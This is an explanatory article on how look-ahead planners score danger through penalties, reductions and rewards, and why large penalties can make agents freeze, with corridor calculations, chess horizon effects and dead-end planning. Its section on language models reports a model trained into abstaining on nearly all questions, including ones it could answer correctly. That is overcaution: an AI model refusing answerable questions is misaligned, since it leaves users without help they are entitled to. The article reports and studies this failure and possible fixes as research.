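# Penalties, reductions and positive rewards in look-ahead planners, and why strong penalties can stop an agent from acting

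## Planners that look ahead, and three ways to score danger

A look-ahead planner is a program that predicts where different courses of action would lead, scores each one, and acts on the best. Chess programs work this way, as do many controllers in chemical plants and oil refineries, where engineers call the method model predictive control. Robotics researchers now build such planners using neural networks that learn to predict the consequences of a movement.

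Danger affects a planner's choice only if it changes the score. A designer can subtract something from the score of a risky plan, multiply that score down, or add something to the scores of plans that turn out well or stay safe. Sometimes these three methods produce identical behaviour. In other cases the agent takes risks that the designer meant to rule out, or it stops moving because doing nothing has become the best-scoring plan. Much of the difference depends on what a score of zero stands for, which is easy to overlook.

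### How a planner picks its next step

*LaLa-World* (2026), a paper on robot planning, gives the example of someone who wants to move a cup, imagines the results of several movements and picks the one that brings the cup closest to the right spot. To do the same, a planner needs explicit states, actions and a model. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the cup and the gripper. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. A *model* takes a state and an action and predicts the next state or, where chance plays a part, the probabilities of several next states. The planner looks further ahead by feeding each predicted state back into the model, up to its *horizon*, the number of steps it simulates.

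The designer also attaches a number, the *reward*, to what happens at each step. The sum of the rewards along a course of events is the *return*. Many designers discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) uses a factor of 0.9 in one experiment, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value. When chance plays a part, one plan can lead to different returns, and the usual planner averages them, weighting each by its probability. An agent that always takes the option with the highest average is an *expected-value maximiser*.

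*MA-WAM* (2026) describes a planner for teams of agents. At each decision, the planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences of equal length. It runs each one through the model from the current state, adds up the predicted rewards without discounting, and selects the sequence with the highest total. The agents carry out only the first action of that sequence and observe what happens, and the planner starts again from that observation. Restarting from a real observation discards the errors that accumulated in the previous simulation.

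Replanning also means that the agent never commits to a whole plan. An agent that has "decided to cross the room" has only decided to take one step, after which it compares every alternative again, including waiting. If waiting scores best now and nothing in the situation changes, it will score best again at the next step.

No planner can try every possible sequence of actions, so the method of drawing candidates matters too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes two well-known designs. PlaNet samples action sequences at random, keeps those with high predicted returns, fits a bell curve to them, samples again from that curve, and repeats. TD-MPC2 blends its best sequences, giving more weight to those with higher predicted returns, and adds an estimate of the value beyond the horizon. Neither design can pick a sequence that never appears among its candidates, however good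 it is, so a planner can choose to do nothing only if doing nothing is one of the candidates. The survey's main requirement for such planners is that they rank the relevant actions correctly and fast enough that the agent is not acting on stale observations.

### A corridor with a 1% risk at every step

Suppose an agent stands at one end of a corridor, ten steps from a goal worth 10 at the other end. Each step has a 1% chance of a fall, which ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish). The agent can also wait where it is, which scores 0. Later rewards are not discounted, and the horizon is long enough to include the goal.

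The chance of getting through one step is 0.99. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.99^10, or about 0.9044, so the chance of a fall somewhere along the way is about 9.56%. This is slightly less than 10%, the sum of the ten risks, because an agent that falls at the third step cannot fall again at the seventh.

A fall is a loss for this agent even if the designer sets no penalty for it, because the episode ends and the agent can no longer earn the reward of 10. Geibel and Wysotzki note the same effect in one of their tests, a six-by-six grid with dangerous squares along two edges. The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering a goal square and 0 for everything else. Entering a dangerous square carries no explicit punishment, but it carries an implicit one because the agent can collect no reward afterwards. The designer has to decide whether that loss is enough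 and, if not, how to add to it.

Giving the planner the far end of the corridor as its goal, without any numbers, would not settle whether getting there is worth a 9.56% chance of a fall. For that, the planner needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. Older AI planners did use goals of this kind, which are conditions that a plan either satisfies or fails to satisfy. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) interprets them using decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. It defines a goal as a proposition that the agent prefers to its opposite, all else being equal. A hungry monkey prefers having bananas to not having them, but it might slip on a peel on the way, and a plan that considers only the bananas ignores that risk. The paper concludes that achieving a goal need not raise the agent's expected utility (its average score over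 possible outcomes), because the goal may bring bad consequences with it.

### Three scoring rules

Write R for a plan's average return before the designer adds anything about danger, and p for the probability that the plan leads to danger. In the corridor, p is 9.56% for the plan of walking to the end and zero for waiting. The three rules then look like this:

| Rule | Score of a plan | What the designer chooses |
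|---|---|---|
| Penalty | R − C × p | C, a fixed amount to subtract when danger occurs |
| Reduction | R × f | f, a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as p rises |
| Positive reward | R + B × q | B, an amount to add for a good or safe outcome that has probability q |

The names are plain descriptions, and a designer can combine the rules.

The penalty is the most familiar of the three. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes it as common practice in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, and says practitioners usually treat its size as a heuristic. The planner averages over what might happen, so a danger with probability p and a penalty of C each time it occurs enters the score as C × p.

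Geibel and Wysotzki arrive at the same rule from another direction. They define *risk* as the probability of ever entering an error state, which is a dangerous or undesirable state that ends the episode. In much of finance, "risk" instead means how much the return varies. They give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes some threshold. The return is the plant's yield, and they thought it wrong for the same quantity to reflect the harm of an explosion that could kill people. So they measure risk separately and set a limit on it. To find a good policy within that limit, their algorithm combines the two in a weighted score, ξ × R − p, where R is the return, p is the risk, and the weight ξ sets how much the return counts against the risk. They show that when return and risk share the same discount factor, this score leads to the same best policies as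 an extra reward of −1/ξ on entering an error state, which is a penalty with C equal to 1/ξ. A weight of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 2, and a weight close to zero corresponds to a very large penalty.

Mhamed and Gu (2023) use the reduction in *SCPO*. They hold that a reward obtained by unsafe means should not count, so they multiply each reward by the probability that the agent goes on to produce a safe trajectory after taking the action. This factor is 0 if the action always leads to a violation and 1 if it never does. They also consider raising the factor to a power k. An action with an even chance of leading to a violation keeps half its reward at k = 1 and a quarter at k = 2. As k approaches infinity, only perfectly safe actions keep any reward.

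Both papers concern agents that learn a policy (a rule for which action to take in which state) from experience. A look-ahead planner instead simulates its options at every step, but it can still score each simulated sequence of events with either formula.

Designers use positive rewards both for reaching the goal and for remaining safe. A reward for remaining safe can work much like a penalty for failure, as in the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The designer can give a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up. Alternatively, the designer can give no reward for those steps, apply a penalty of 1 when the pole falls, and discount the future so that a later fall lowers the score less than an early one. In both versions, the agent scores highest by keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

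### When "bad" and "less good" are the same

The pole is one case of a general rule. Multiplying every option's total score by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every total, doesn't change an expected-value maximiser's choices. If plan X beats plan Y by a margin d, then after multiplying every score by a and adding b, X beats Y by a × d, which is still positive. This also holds when outcomes depend on chance, because the probabilities sum to 1, so each plan's expected score is also multiplied by a and increased by b.

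The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and finds Bangkok exactly as attractive as a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can be scored 0, 0.75 and 1, or equally well 1, 4 and 5, which multiplies each original score by four and adds one. Both sets describe the same preferences. Subtracting 10 from each number in the second set puts all three holidays below zero, yet the traveller still goes to Cardiff. Without further assumptions, the numbers represent only the relative sizes of the gaps between options, not an absolute utility for any option.

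This explains why Geibel and Wysotzki's weighted score behaves like a penalty, since dividing ξ × R − p by ξ gives R − p/ξ. It also shows how a safety bonus can act as a penalty. Suppose a designer gives a bonus of B at the end of any episode that passes without danger. This happens with probability 1 − p, so a plan scores R + B × (1 − p), which equals (R − B × p) + B. The part in brackets is the penalty rule with C equal to B. The final B is added to every plan's score, so it doesn't change which plan an expected-value maximiser chooses. A bonus of 5 for staying safe and a penalty of 5 for danger therefore lead to the same choices, provided that waiting, which is safe, also earns the bonus.

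This result has two limits. First, a planner that blends its best sequences, as TD-MPC2 does, may blend them in different proportions after a rescaling, because larger gaps between scores can shift more weight to the top sequence. Second, the result covers only how an agent chooses. An agent that learns from sampled rewards can learn more slowly when the designer shifts all the rewards far from zero, even though the behaviour it should end up with is the same.

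### Where zero does matter

The invariance depends on changing every total in the same way, and three common features of planning problems break that condition. One is a waiting option whose score stays fixed while the others change. For example, if the left branch of a forked path scores 4 and the right branch scores 1, lowering both by 5 gives −1 and −4. An agent already at the fork still goes left, by the same margin of 3. But an agent that hasn't reached the fork, and can stay at home for a score of 0, sets out before the change and stays at home after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* allow for this case by saying that ratios of distances from a privileged option with zero utility become meaningful. In the corridor, waiting is that option, and the agent freezes once a penalty pushes every active plan's score below 0.

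Episodes of different lengths also break the condition. Adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 3 to the total for a three-step plan and 10 to the total for a ten-step plan. This is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but otherwise it favours plans that keep the episode going, while subtracting 1 per step favours plans that end it soon.

Adding the same amount to every plan's return can also change which plan wins when danger is scored by multiplication, because each plan has its own reduction factor. For example, a risky plan with a return of 10 and a factor of 0.7 beats a safe plan with a return of 6 and a factor of 1, by 7 to 6. If 10 is added to both returns before the factors are applied, the safe plan wins by 16 to 14. When a return is negative, a reduction raises the plan's score instead of lowering it. Mhamed and Gu assume for their own method that rewards are never negative.

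## How a penalty makes waiting the best plan

Let G stand for the worth of the goal, which is 10 in the corridor. The agent collects it only if nothing goes wrong, which has probability 1 − p, so the plan's average return R is (1 − p) × G. The penalty rule then subtracts p × C. Waiting scores 0, so the planner sets out only if

(1 − p) × G > p × C.

Solving for p gives

p < G / (G + C).

The right-hand side is the *tolerated risk*, the probability of danger below which acting scores higher than waiting. It depends only on the ratio of C to G. With no penalty it is 100%, because any chance of reaching the goal beats a score of 0. A penalty equal to the goal's worth lowers it to 50%, and one nine times the goal's worth lowers it to 10%.

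### The threshold in the corridor

Crossing the corridor carries a 9.56% chance of a fall and has an average return of 9.04, so with a penalty it scores 9.04 − 0.0956 × C. That reaches zero when C is about 94.6. Below this figure the agent walks to the goal, and above it the agent stays where it is. The threshold depends heavily on distance:

| Steps to the goal | Chance of a fall | Penalty above which the agent waits |
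|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 990 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 194 |
| 10 | 9.56% | 94.6 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 44.9 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 15.3 |

Doubling the corridor from ten steps to twenty more than halves the threshold, because the longer walk makes a fall more likely and the reward less likely. With C at 150, an agent at the start of the ten-step corridor never moves, but the same agent would finish the walk if it were placed halfway along.

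Waiting is sometimes the right choice. With a penalty of 10,000 for a fall and a reward of 10 for the goal, avoiding one fall is worth giving up a thousand trips to the goal. If a fall would kill a bystander, the designer may intend that trade-off, and the agent is right to stay put. The penalty is too high if the designer picked 10,000 only because it is a big number and would accept, say, a 1% risk of a fall, which corresponds to a penalty of 990. Here, *freezing* means waiting, step after step, even though a plan exists that the designer would consider worthwhile.

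At C = 10,000, the tolerated risk is 10/10,010, or just under 0.1% for the whole crossing. Over ten steps, that allows about one fall per 10,000 steps. The planner compares this figure with the risk its model predicts, which may be much higher than the real risk. Suppose the corridor is perfectly safe, but the model has learned from limited data and never predicts less than a 0.1% chance of falling at any step. Over ten steps, the predicted risk is about 1%, ten times the tolerated risk. The crossing therefore scores about −90, and the agent waits even though it could cross safely.

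### What has to hold at the same time

An agent freezes only when waiting is among the candidate plans and carries no penalty, every useful plan carries some estimated danger, and the danger penalty C is large compared with the reward within the planner's look-ahead. If any of these conditions fails, the agent moves. For instance, if the designer penalizes waiting by an amount w, the tolerated risk rises from G/(G + C) to (G + w)/(G + C), and once w equals C the agent will accept any risk short of certain disaster. If even one route to the goal has no estimated danger, its score stays at G however large C becomes, and the planner takes it.

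As a penalty grows, it often makes an agent stop without first making it more careful. Suppose danger carries a penalty C, and waiting scores 0. The agent can run, with an average return of 10 and a 10% chance of danger, or creep, with a return of 4 and a 5% chance of danger. Creeping beats waiting only when C is below 80, but running still scores 2 at C = 80 and doesn't fall to zero until C = 100. The agent therefore runs when C is below 100 and waits when C is above 100, and it never creeps.

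*Vulcan* (2018), a paper on planning under a limit on the probability of failure, gives an example with three actions. The limit allows more risk for plans that earn more. The riskiest action breaks the limit, and the middle one earns the most within it. With a penalty below 125 the planner picks the riskiest action, and above 125 it jumps to the most cautious one. At exactly 125 those two tie, and the middle action never scores highest at any penalty. The thesis *Risk-aware Path and Motion Planning for a Tethered Aerial Visual Assistant* (2020) describes the same problem in planners that put both reward and risk into the reward function, which can switch abruptly from too much risk to too much caution. A designer who tunes the penalty C by watching the agent may therefore see no warning before it stops acting.

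Game-playing programs also show this behaviour. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) describes it in Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates many continuations and averages their scores. In the paper's running example, a platform-game character has to jump over deadly gaps to reach the right-hand side of the screen. Most simulated jumps succeed, but the few that end in death lower the average score for jumping below the steady, mediocre score for standing still, so the character stays where it is. Researchers in the field call such play "cowardly".

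The remedies that Joppen and Fürnkranz compare all change how the program combines its simulated scores. One, called MixMax, blends the average with the best score seen, giving the best score a weight of 0.25 in their experiments. In the corridor, this would raise the freezing threshold from 94.6 to about 129. They point out that a single lucky survival can make a deadly action look attractive under MixMax. Their own method ignores the size of the scores and picks jumping if it turns out better than standing still more often than it turns out worse. An agent using it would cross the corridor at any penalty, because 90% of crossings succeed, but it would also accept a 49% chance of death. That may be fine in a video game, where the scores for winning and dying are arbitrary, but it discards the information a designer used the penalty to express.

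### Why a frozen agent stays frozen

Replanning doesn't get a frozen agent moving, because waiting leaves its estimate of the risk unchanged, so waiting is again the best plan at the next step. The agent could have learned that the corridor is safe by moving. Suppose it starts by treating every possible fall rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, its estimate of the chance of a fall after n crossings without one is 1/(n + 2), which is one half before the first crossing. With C at 10,000, the agent accepts a chance of at most 1 in 1,001, so it would need evidence from about 1,000 successful crossings before attempting one itself. That evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as a simulator, another agent's experience, or trials under a much smaller penalty.

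A planner that estimates risk by random simulation can behave differently, because it draws new samples each time it replans. An agent in the original corridor might have C at 10,000 and compare walking to the end with waiting by simulating only twenty crossings at a time. One simulated fall is enough to make it wait. But about 13% of the time, all twenty simulated crossings succeed, so the agent estimates zero risk and takes a step before simulating twenty more. If it doesn't fall, it reaches the goal after about 35 turns on average, having run the same 9.56% risk as an agent with no penalty. The huge penalty therefore delays the agent without making it safer. With more samples, the agent would behave more as the formula predicts, which in this corridor means freezing.

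### When the goal lies beyond the horizon

So far the planner could simulate all the way to the goal, but with a horizon of five steps it cannot. From the start of the corridor, a five-step walk has a 4.9% chance of a fall and earns nothing, because it ends five steps short of the goal. The walk therefore scores −0.049 × C, while waiting scores 0.

Any positive penalty therefore makes this planner wait, even a penalty of 1, which would hardly matter to a planner with a ten-step horizon. The reward within its horizon is 0, so under the general rule it tolerates a risk of 0/(0 + C) = 0. If the designer removes the penalty altogether, every five-step plan ties at 0 and the agent still has no reason to head for the goal.

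A longer horizon solves the problem but requires more computation. A designer can also add an estimate of the value beyond the horizon, as TD-MPC2 does, or reward progress towards the goal using a function called a potential. But if the agent learns the value estimate from its own experience and has only ever waited, it has never seen the reward of 10, and the estimate may well be zero.

In the five-step case, a good outcome lies beyond the planner's look-ahead. Chess programs have long had trouble with bad outcomes beyond their search depth, a problem Berliner (1973) named the *horizon effect* in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. Programs of the time searched a few moves ahead and then scored the resulting position with a formula that mostly counted pieces. Berliner (1974) wrote in *Chess as Problem Solving* that, for the program, "anything that is not detectable at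 evaluation time does not exist".

In Berliner's example, White is to play and Black is about to trap White's bishop by advancing a pawn. The program looks three half-moves ahead. If White retreats the bishop, Black advances the pawn and the search finds that the bishop is lost. But if White first pushes a pawn that Black has to capture, the exchange uses up two half-moves, and the trap closes after the search has ended. The program scores this line as if the bishop survives, so it gives up the pawn. The threat is still there on the next move, and the program looks for something else to give up, perhaps a rook for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, until a winning position became hopeless.

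Chess requires a move every turn, so these programs could not freeze, but they repeatedly accepted smaller losses to delay a larger one. In a planner with a penalty, the size of C determines how much delay is worth. Suppose a danger with a penalty of 10,000 is certain to occur at the fifth step, and the agent can accept a loss of 500 to move it to the sixth. With a five-step horizon, delaying scores −500 and not delaying scores −10,000, so the agent delays. One step later the danger is again five steps away, and the agent delays again. After ten delays it has lost 5,000 and is no safer.

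As an early fix, some programs searched their preferred line two half-moves further to check that the advantage persisted. Berliner found that this catches threats that take one move to carry out but misses those that take two or more. He thought that shifting the horizon could not deal with the problem adequately. He preferred to continue the search until the position settled down, or to keep a description of each threat and check at the end whether it had really gone away.

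He also identified an opposite error, the *positive* horizon effect, in which a program takes a gain too early because its search is too short to show that a better version will still be available later. In one of his positions, White can push a pawn at once and win a knight for it. Two bishop moves first would have forced the pawn through to become a queen without letting Black give up the knight, but that takes longer than the program searches. A short search can therefore make a program act too soon as well as keep it from acting, depending on whether the reward or the danger falls within the search.

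### When waiting is dangerous too

So far, freezing has depended on waiting being safe. Suppose the agent's end of the corridor also has a hazard: at each step there is a 0.3% chance that something falls from the ceiling, with the same penalty as a fall in the corridor. The goal is safe, and the planner looks fifty steps ahead. Waiting then has a 13.95% chance of danger (1 − 0.997^50), compared with 9.56% for crossing. At C = 10,000, waiting scores about −1,395 and crossing about −947, so the agent crosses even though both scores are terrible.

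The agent would cross at any penalty, and raising the penalty C only increases crossing's advantage over waiting. As C grows, the reward matters less, and the planner eventually chooses the plan with the least estimated danger. That plan is often to wait, which is why large penalties have a reputation for stopping agents from acting. When waiting is more dangerous, a large penalty makes the agent act.

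The result depends on two details that a designer could easily overlook, the safety of the goal and the planner's horizon. If the goal is no safer than the starting point, so that the 0.3% hazard continues for the forty steps after the agent arrives, the total risk of crossing rises to 19.8%. Crossing then beats waiting only while C is below about 154. A planner that looks ten steps ahead calculates a 2.96% risk from waiting, and it waits once C exceeds about 137. The accumulated risk of waiting exceeds the risk of the corridor only when the horizon is at least 34 steps. An agent with a shorter horizon can therefore stay under a crumbling ceiling indefinitely, because at every step waiting looks safer than crossing.

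### Infinite penalties

A designer who wants to rule out a disaster completely might set C to infinity. This works as intended if at least one useful plan carries no danger, because every risky plan then scores minus infinity and the planner picks the best of the rest. If only waiting is free of danger, the agent waits, even when the alternative has a one-in-a-trillion chance of going wrong. If every plan carries some danger, including waiting, they all score minus infinity. The planner then can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 99% risk, and its choice depends on something like the order in which the program lists its options. In ordinary computer arithmetic, zero times infinity is also undefined, so even a perfectly safe plan may not receive a usable score.

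Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, studied this breakdown in problems where an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest cost but may enter a *dead end*, a state from which it can never reach the goal. In their example of planning an ascent of Mount Everest, climbers can die on every route, so if the penalty for death is infinite, every route has an infinite expected cost. Their remedy is to treat the risk of failure separately from cost. The planner first finds the plans with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then chooses among them the one with the lowest expected cost over the attempts that succeed.

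In the corridor, this ranking would make the agent walk, because waiting has no chance of reaching the goal. A planner that first minimised the probability of a *fall* would choose to wait. Both rules place safety above cost, but only the first counts never arriving as a failure. Maximising the probability of success is probably right for climbers who have already decided to go up, but it may not be for a delivery robot that could just stay in the warehouse.

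Kolobov and colleagues also treat the case of a finite penalty, D. Their agent gives up and incurs D whenever the expected cost of continuing would be D or more. This is equivalent to giving the agent an extra action, available everywhere, that incurs D and ends the task. In their example, somebody has an expensive concert ticket and remembers the concert only on the day. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, and a regular flight with a connection might not. Since missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, the sensible choice is the regular flight.

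In this scheme the agent receives the same penalty for giving up as for failing, which removes the main condition for freezing. The penalty for crossing the corridor is 0.0956 × D plus the penalty for walking, and the penalty for giving up is D, so the agent crosses unless the walking penalty is more than about 0.9 × D. Increasing D makes crossing even more favourable. In the scheme where the agent froze at a penalty of 94.6, waiting had no matching penalty.

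Kolobov and colleagues also prove that each problem has a finite penalty D above which the planner makes the same choices as under their two-stage ranking. In a small example, one action costs 1 and has an even chance of ending in a dead end, while another costs 3 and always succeeds. At D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3. Above 4, the planner chooses the safe action, as it would under an infinite penalty. On 21 benchmark problems, D = 500 gave plans as good as those under an infinite penalty, and the planner found them at least ten times faster. But the researchers knew of no principled way to choose D in advance, so the user has to guess a large enough value from the problem.

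### Answering or abstaining

Language models face a one-step version of the same choice when they can either answer a question or reply "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests encourage guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. This is the case C = 0, where the tolerated risk is 100% and a guess is never worse than abstaining. The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions and giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a deduction of t/(1 − t) for a mistake.

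If the model's answer is correct with probability q, answering scores q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. The corridor rule gives the same result: with G = 1 and C = t/(1 − t), the tolerated risk G/(G + C) is 1 − t. A target of 50% requires a deduction of 1 point, and a target of 90% requires 9. For 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds. Several exams for people have used such deductions, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

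The formula describes what a model should do to maximise its score, but until recently training mostly didn't produce that behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced an earlier failure to a common training method that samples a group of responses to each question, compares each reward with the group's average, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Most groups contain only one or two different reward values. When there are two, the division cancels the size of the gap between them, so a deduction of 9 produces the same training signal as a deduction of 1.

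After they removed the division, questions with high targets began to dominate the training and destabilise it, because the deduction grows without limit as the target approaches 100%. At a target of 99%, it is 99 points. So they multiplied all the rewards for a question by a positive factor that shrinks as the target rises, and introduced this factor gradually during training. Since it applies equally to correct answers, mistakes and abstentions, it doesn't change which choice is best. They tested a four-billion-parameter model trained this way on eight benchmarks. As the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, its average abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target.

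Without such corrections, a small change in the score for abstaining can cause a sudden drop in how often a model answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports training runs that gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the score for abstaining. When abstaining scored −1, the same as a mistake, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9 the share of questions they answered dropped abruptly, and raising the score further, up to 0, brought no gradual change. A model that maximises its expected score should have changed smoothly, needing 0% confidence to answer when abstaining scored −1, 5% at −0.9 and 50% at 0. The division that He and colleagues identified would explain the jump, since it turns even a gap of 0.1 between a mistake and an abstention into a full-strength training signal.

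Penalizing waiting more heavily is an option here too. *TIAR* (2026) proposes scoring abstention by how often the model's sampled attempts at the question succeed. Abstaining earns 1 if all of them fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. The model should still answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, as it should under fixed scores of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. But it now loses points for abstaining on a question it can answer.

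*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that almost stopped answering questions, even ones it knew well. The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less on a separate set of questions that it knew well. When the researchers forced it to answer those questions, it still got 94–97% of them right, so under the scoring rule it should have answered nearly all of them.

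The hard questions caused the collapse. When the researchers removed the reward signal from those questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000. Their explanation is that a model's tendency to abstain is partly shared between questions, so training it to abstain on hard questions also makes it abstain on easy ones. Once the model almost never answers, it almost never receives the reward for answering correctly, so nothing pushes it back towards answering. Training of this kind normally includes a term that pulls the model towards its original behaviour, but that pull weakens by the same factor. As the model abstains more, its average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

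A larger model, with seven billion parameters, collapsed just as fast and answered almost no questions for roughly 6,000 steps before it recovered. This result comes from a single run, and all the experiments used one family of models and a mixture of questions designed to make blanket answering a losing strategy. Che and colleagues suggest keeping abstention out of training. The model must answer every question and state its confidence, and it is rewarded for both correct answers and accurate confidence. The designer applies the penalty only after training, by withholding answers whose confidence falls below the threshold. Because the model keeps answering during training, it keeps getting evidence about which answers are right. With this method, the seven-billion-parameter model ended up answering 98% of the questions with 94% accuracy.

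## How large a penalty has to be

A penalty can be too small as well as too large. If it is too small, the agent heads for a disaster because the rewards it collects on the way outweigh the penalty at the end. This is more likely when the penalty comes long after the choice that leads to it. A car speeding towards a pedestrian makes good progress until the collision, but it reaches a point well before then where braking can no longer prevent the accident. The penalty has to change the planner's choice before that point, while the collision is still many steps away.

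### When failure comes late

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculated how large the penalty must be when chance plays no part. They call a state *irrecoverable* if the agent hasn't failed yet but every sequence of actions leads to failure. They assume that failure comes at most H steps after an unsafe action and that every ordinary reward lies between r_min and r_max. The discount factor is γ. An agent that fails stays in the failed state and loses C at every step from then on.

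After an unsafe action, the best the agent can hope for is the highest reward for H steps, followed by −C for ever. The discounted total is

(r_max × (1 − γ^H) − C × γ^H) / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever. Even if it earns only the lowest reward at every step, its total is r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is certain to score higher when r_min / (1 − γ) exceeds the best total for the unsafe action, which works out as

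C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives these minimum penalties:

| Steps until failure (H) | Penalty per step, γ = 0.9 | Penalty per step, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 193 | 0.65 |
| 100 | about 37,600 | 1.7 |

When γ is 0.9, each extra step of delay reduces the penalty's weight by 10%, so C has to grow by about 11% to compensate. The required penalty therefore doubles with roughly every seven extra steps of delay.

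Losing 193 at every step after a failure is equivalent to a single penalty of about 1,930 at the moment of failure. The penalty has to be this large, even though the agent's return can never exceed 10, because the agent makes its choice fifty steps earlier. Discounting over those steps shrinks the 1,930 to about 9.95, which is what the agent could collect before it fails.

If a planner simulates N steps without discounting, the required penalty doesn't grow exponentially. When the planner subtracts a single penalty C, C only has to exceed (r_max − r_min) × N, which is 50 for a fifty-step horizon if rewards span a range of 1. If the failure lies beyond the horizon, no penalty is large enough.

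The formula covers the worst case, in which unsafe behavior earns the highest possible reward and safe behavior the lowest. A much smaller penalty is often enough. If rewards range from 0.5 to 1, γ is 0.9 and failure follows after one step, the minimum penalty is below zero, because even without a penalty, the worst safe behavior is better than failing.

Thomas and colleagues also extended the guarantee to agents with imperfect models. The model predicts a set of possible next states, and the agent assumes the worst one will occur. If the set always contains the true next state, and some action scores at least as well as earning r_min forever, then the best-scoring action is safe. In situations far from anything the agent has experienced, the set may have to be so large that no action scores that well. In their program, they averaged over several models instead, because assuming the worst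 made the agent too cautious to explore.

The researchers tested the program on four simulated robots. A robot failed if it fell over or, in one case, if its head touched the ground. The program predicted ten steps ahead, used a γ of 0.99, and recalculated C after every episode from the lowest and highest rewards so far. It earned returns similar to or better than those of safety methods that use no model, with a fraction of the failures. When the researchers set C by hand, the program failed less often with larger values but learned the task more slowly.

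### Why a huge penalty can be harmless

The formula sets a minimum penalty but no maximum, and Massiani and colleagues proved that a deterministic world doesn't need one. Their proof uses the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. Outside the kernel, failure is inevitable, and they assume a limit on how long the agent can delay it. Under that assumption, some finite penalty makes every best-scoring controller safe from any state in the kernel. Such a controller also collects as much reward as any controller that never fails. Every larger penalty has the same effect, because raising the penalty lowers only the scores of controllers that fail.

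The minimum penalty again grows exponentially with delay. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a robot on a shelf loses reward until it reaches the far end but gains reward while falling off the near edge, so it has a reason to jump. With their settings, the penalty needed to prevent the jump is about 4.4 when the fall takes one unit of time and about 295 when it takes five. They conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, a designer should penalise the earlier one.

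The minimum penalty also depends on the rest of the reward function. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. With a reward of 1 at the target orbit and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero was enough. When they instead rewarded the satellite for being near the right height at any speed, it could earn rewards in states where it could no longer avoid failure, and the minimum rose to 111. Adding deductions for high speed and thruster use raised it to 136. Larger penalties than necessary are harmless in theory, but they can cause numerical trouble or poor exploration in a learning agent, so Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. However, a designer rarely knows enough about the system to calculate it.

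The corridor is consistent with their theorem, even though a penalty above 94.6 stops the agent there. Waiting is the only plan in the corridor that carries no danger, so its score of 0 is the most that a perfectly safe agent can earn, and an agent that waits meets both of the theorem's conditions. The designer, however, wanted the agent to cross at an acceptable risk. If the agent knew in advance which floor tiles would give way, each route would lead either to a fall or to the goal. A penalty of any size would then eliminate the routes that end in a fall and leave the others with a score of 10.

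Massiani and colleagues expect their result to hold in noisy environments too, if some controller can avoid failure whatever the noise. If no controller can, they expect penalties to make the controller worse at its task and suggest limits on risk instead.

### A death penalty of 500,000

In *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time*, Bandres, Bonet and Geffner (2018) built a look-ahead planner that plays Atari games on a deterministic simulator. The games' own scores gave it little reason to avoid dying. In Space Invaders, losing a life subtracts 1 point while shooting an alien earns at least 5, and in Breakout losing a life doesn't change the score. The researchers therefore multiplied all negative rewards by 50,000 and subtracted 500,000, ten times that factor, for each death.

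The penalty didn't stop the planner from acting. With half a second per move, the planner matched or beat the human score in 22 of 49 games, compared with 19 under the original scoring. With 32 seconds per move, it reached at least three-quarters of the human score in 39 games, up from 34. At half a second, its score rose from 2,360 to 31,140 in Road Runner and from 3,375 to 15,970 in Q*bert, but fell from 7,640 to 3,540 in Time Pilot. Each game's score is an average of only five runs, so three extra games are weak evidence that the penalty improves play, but the results are much better evidence that it doesn't generally stop the planner from playing.

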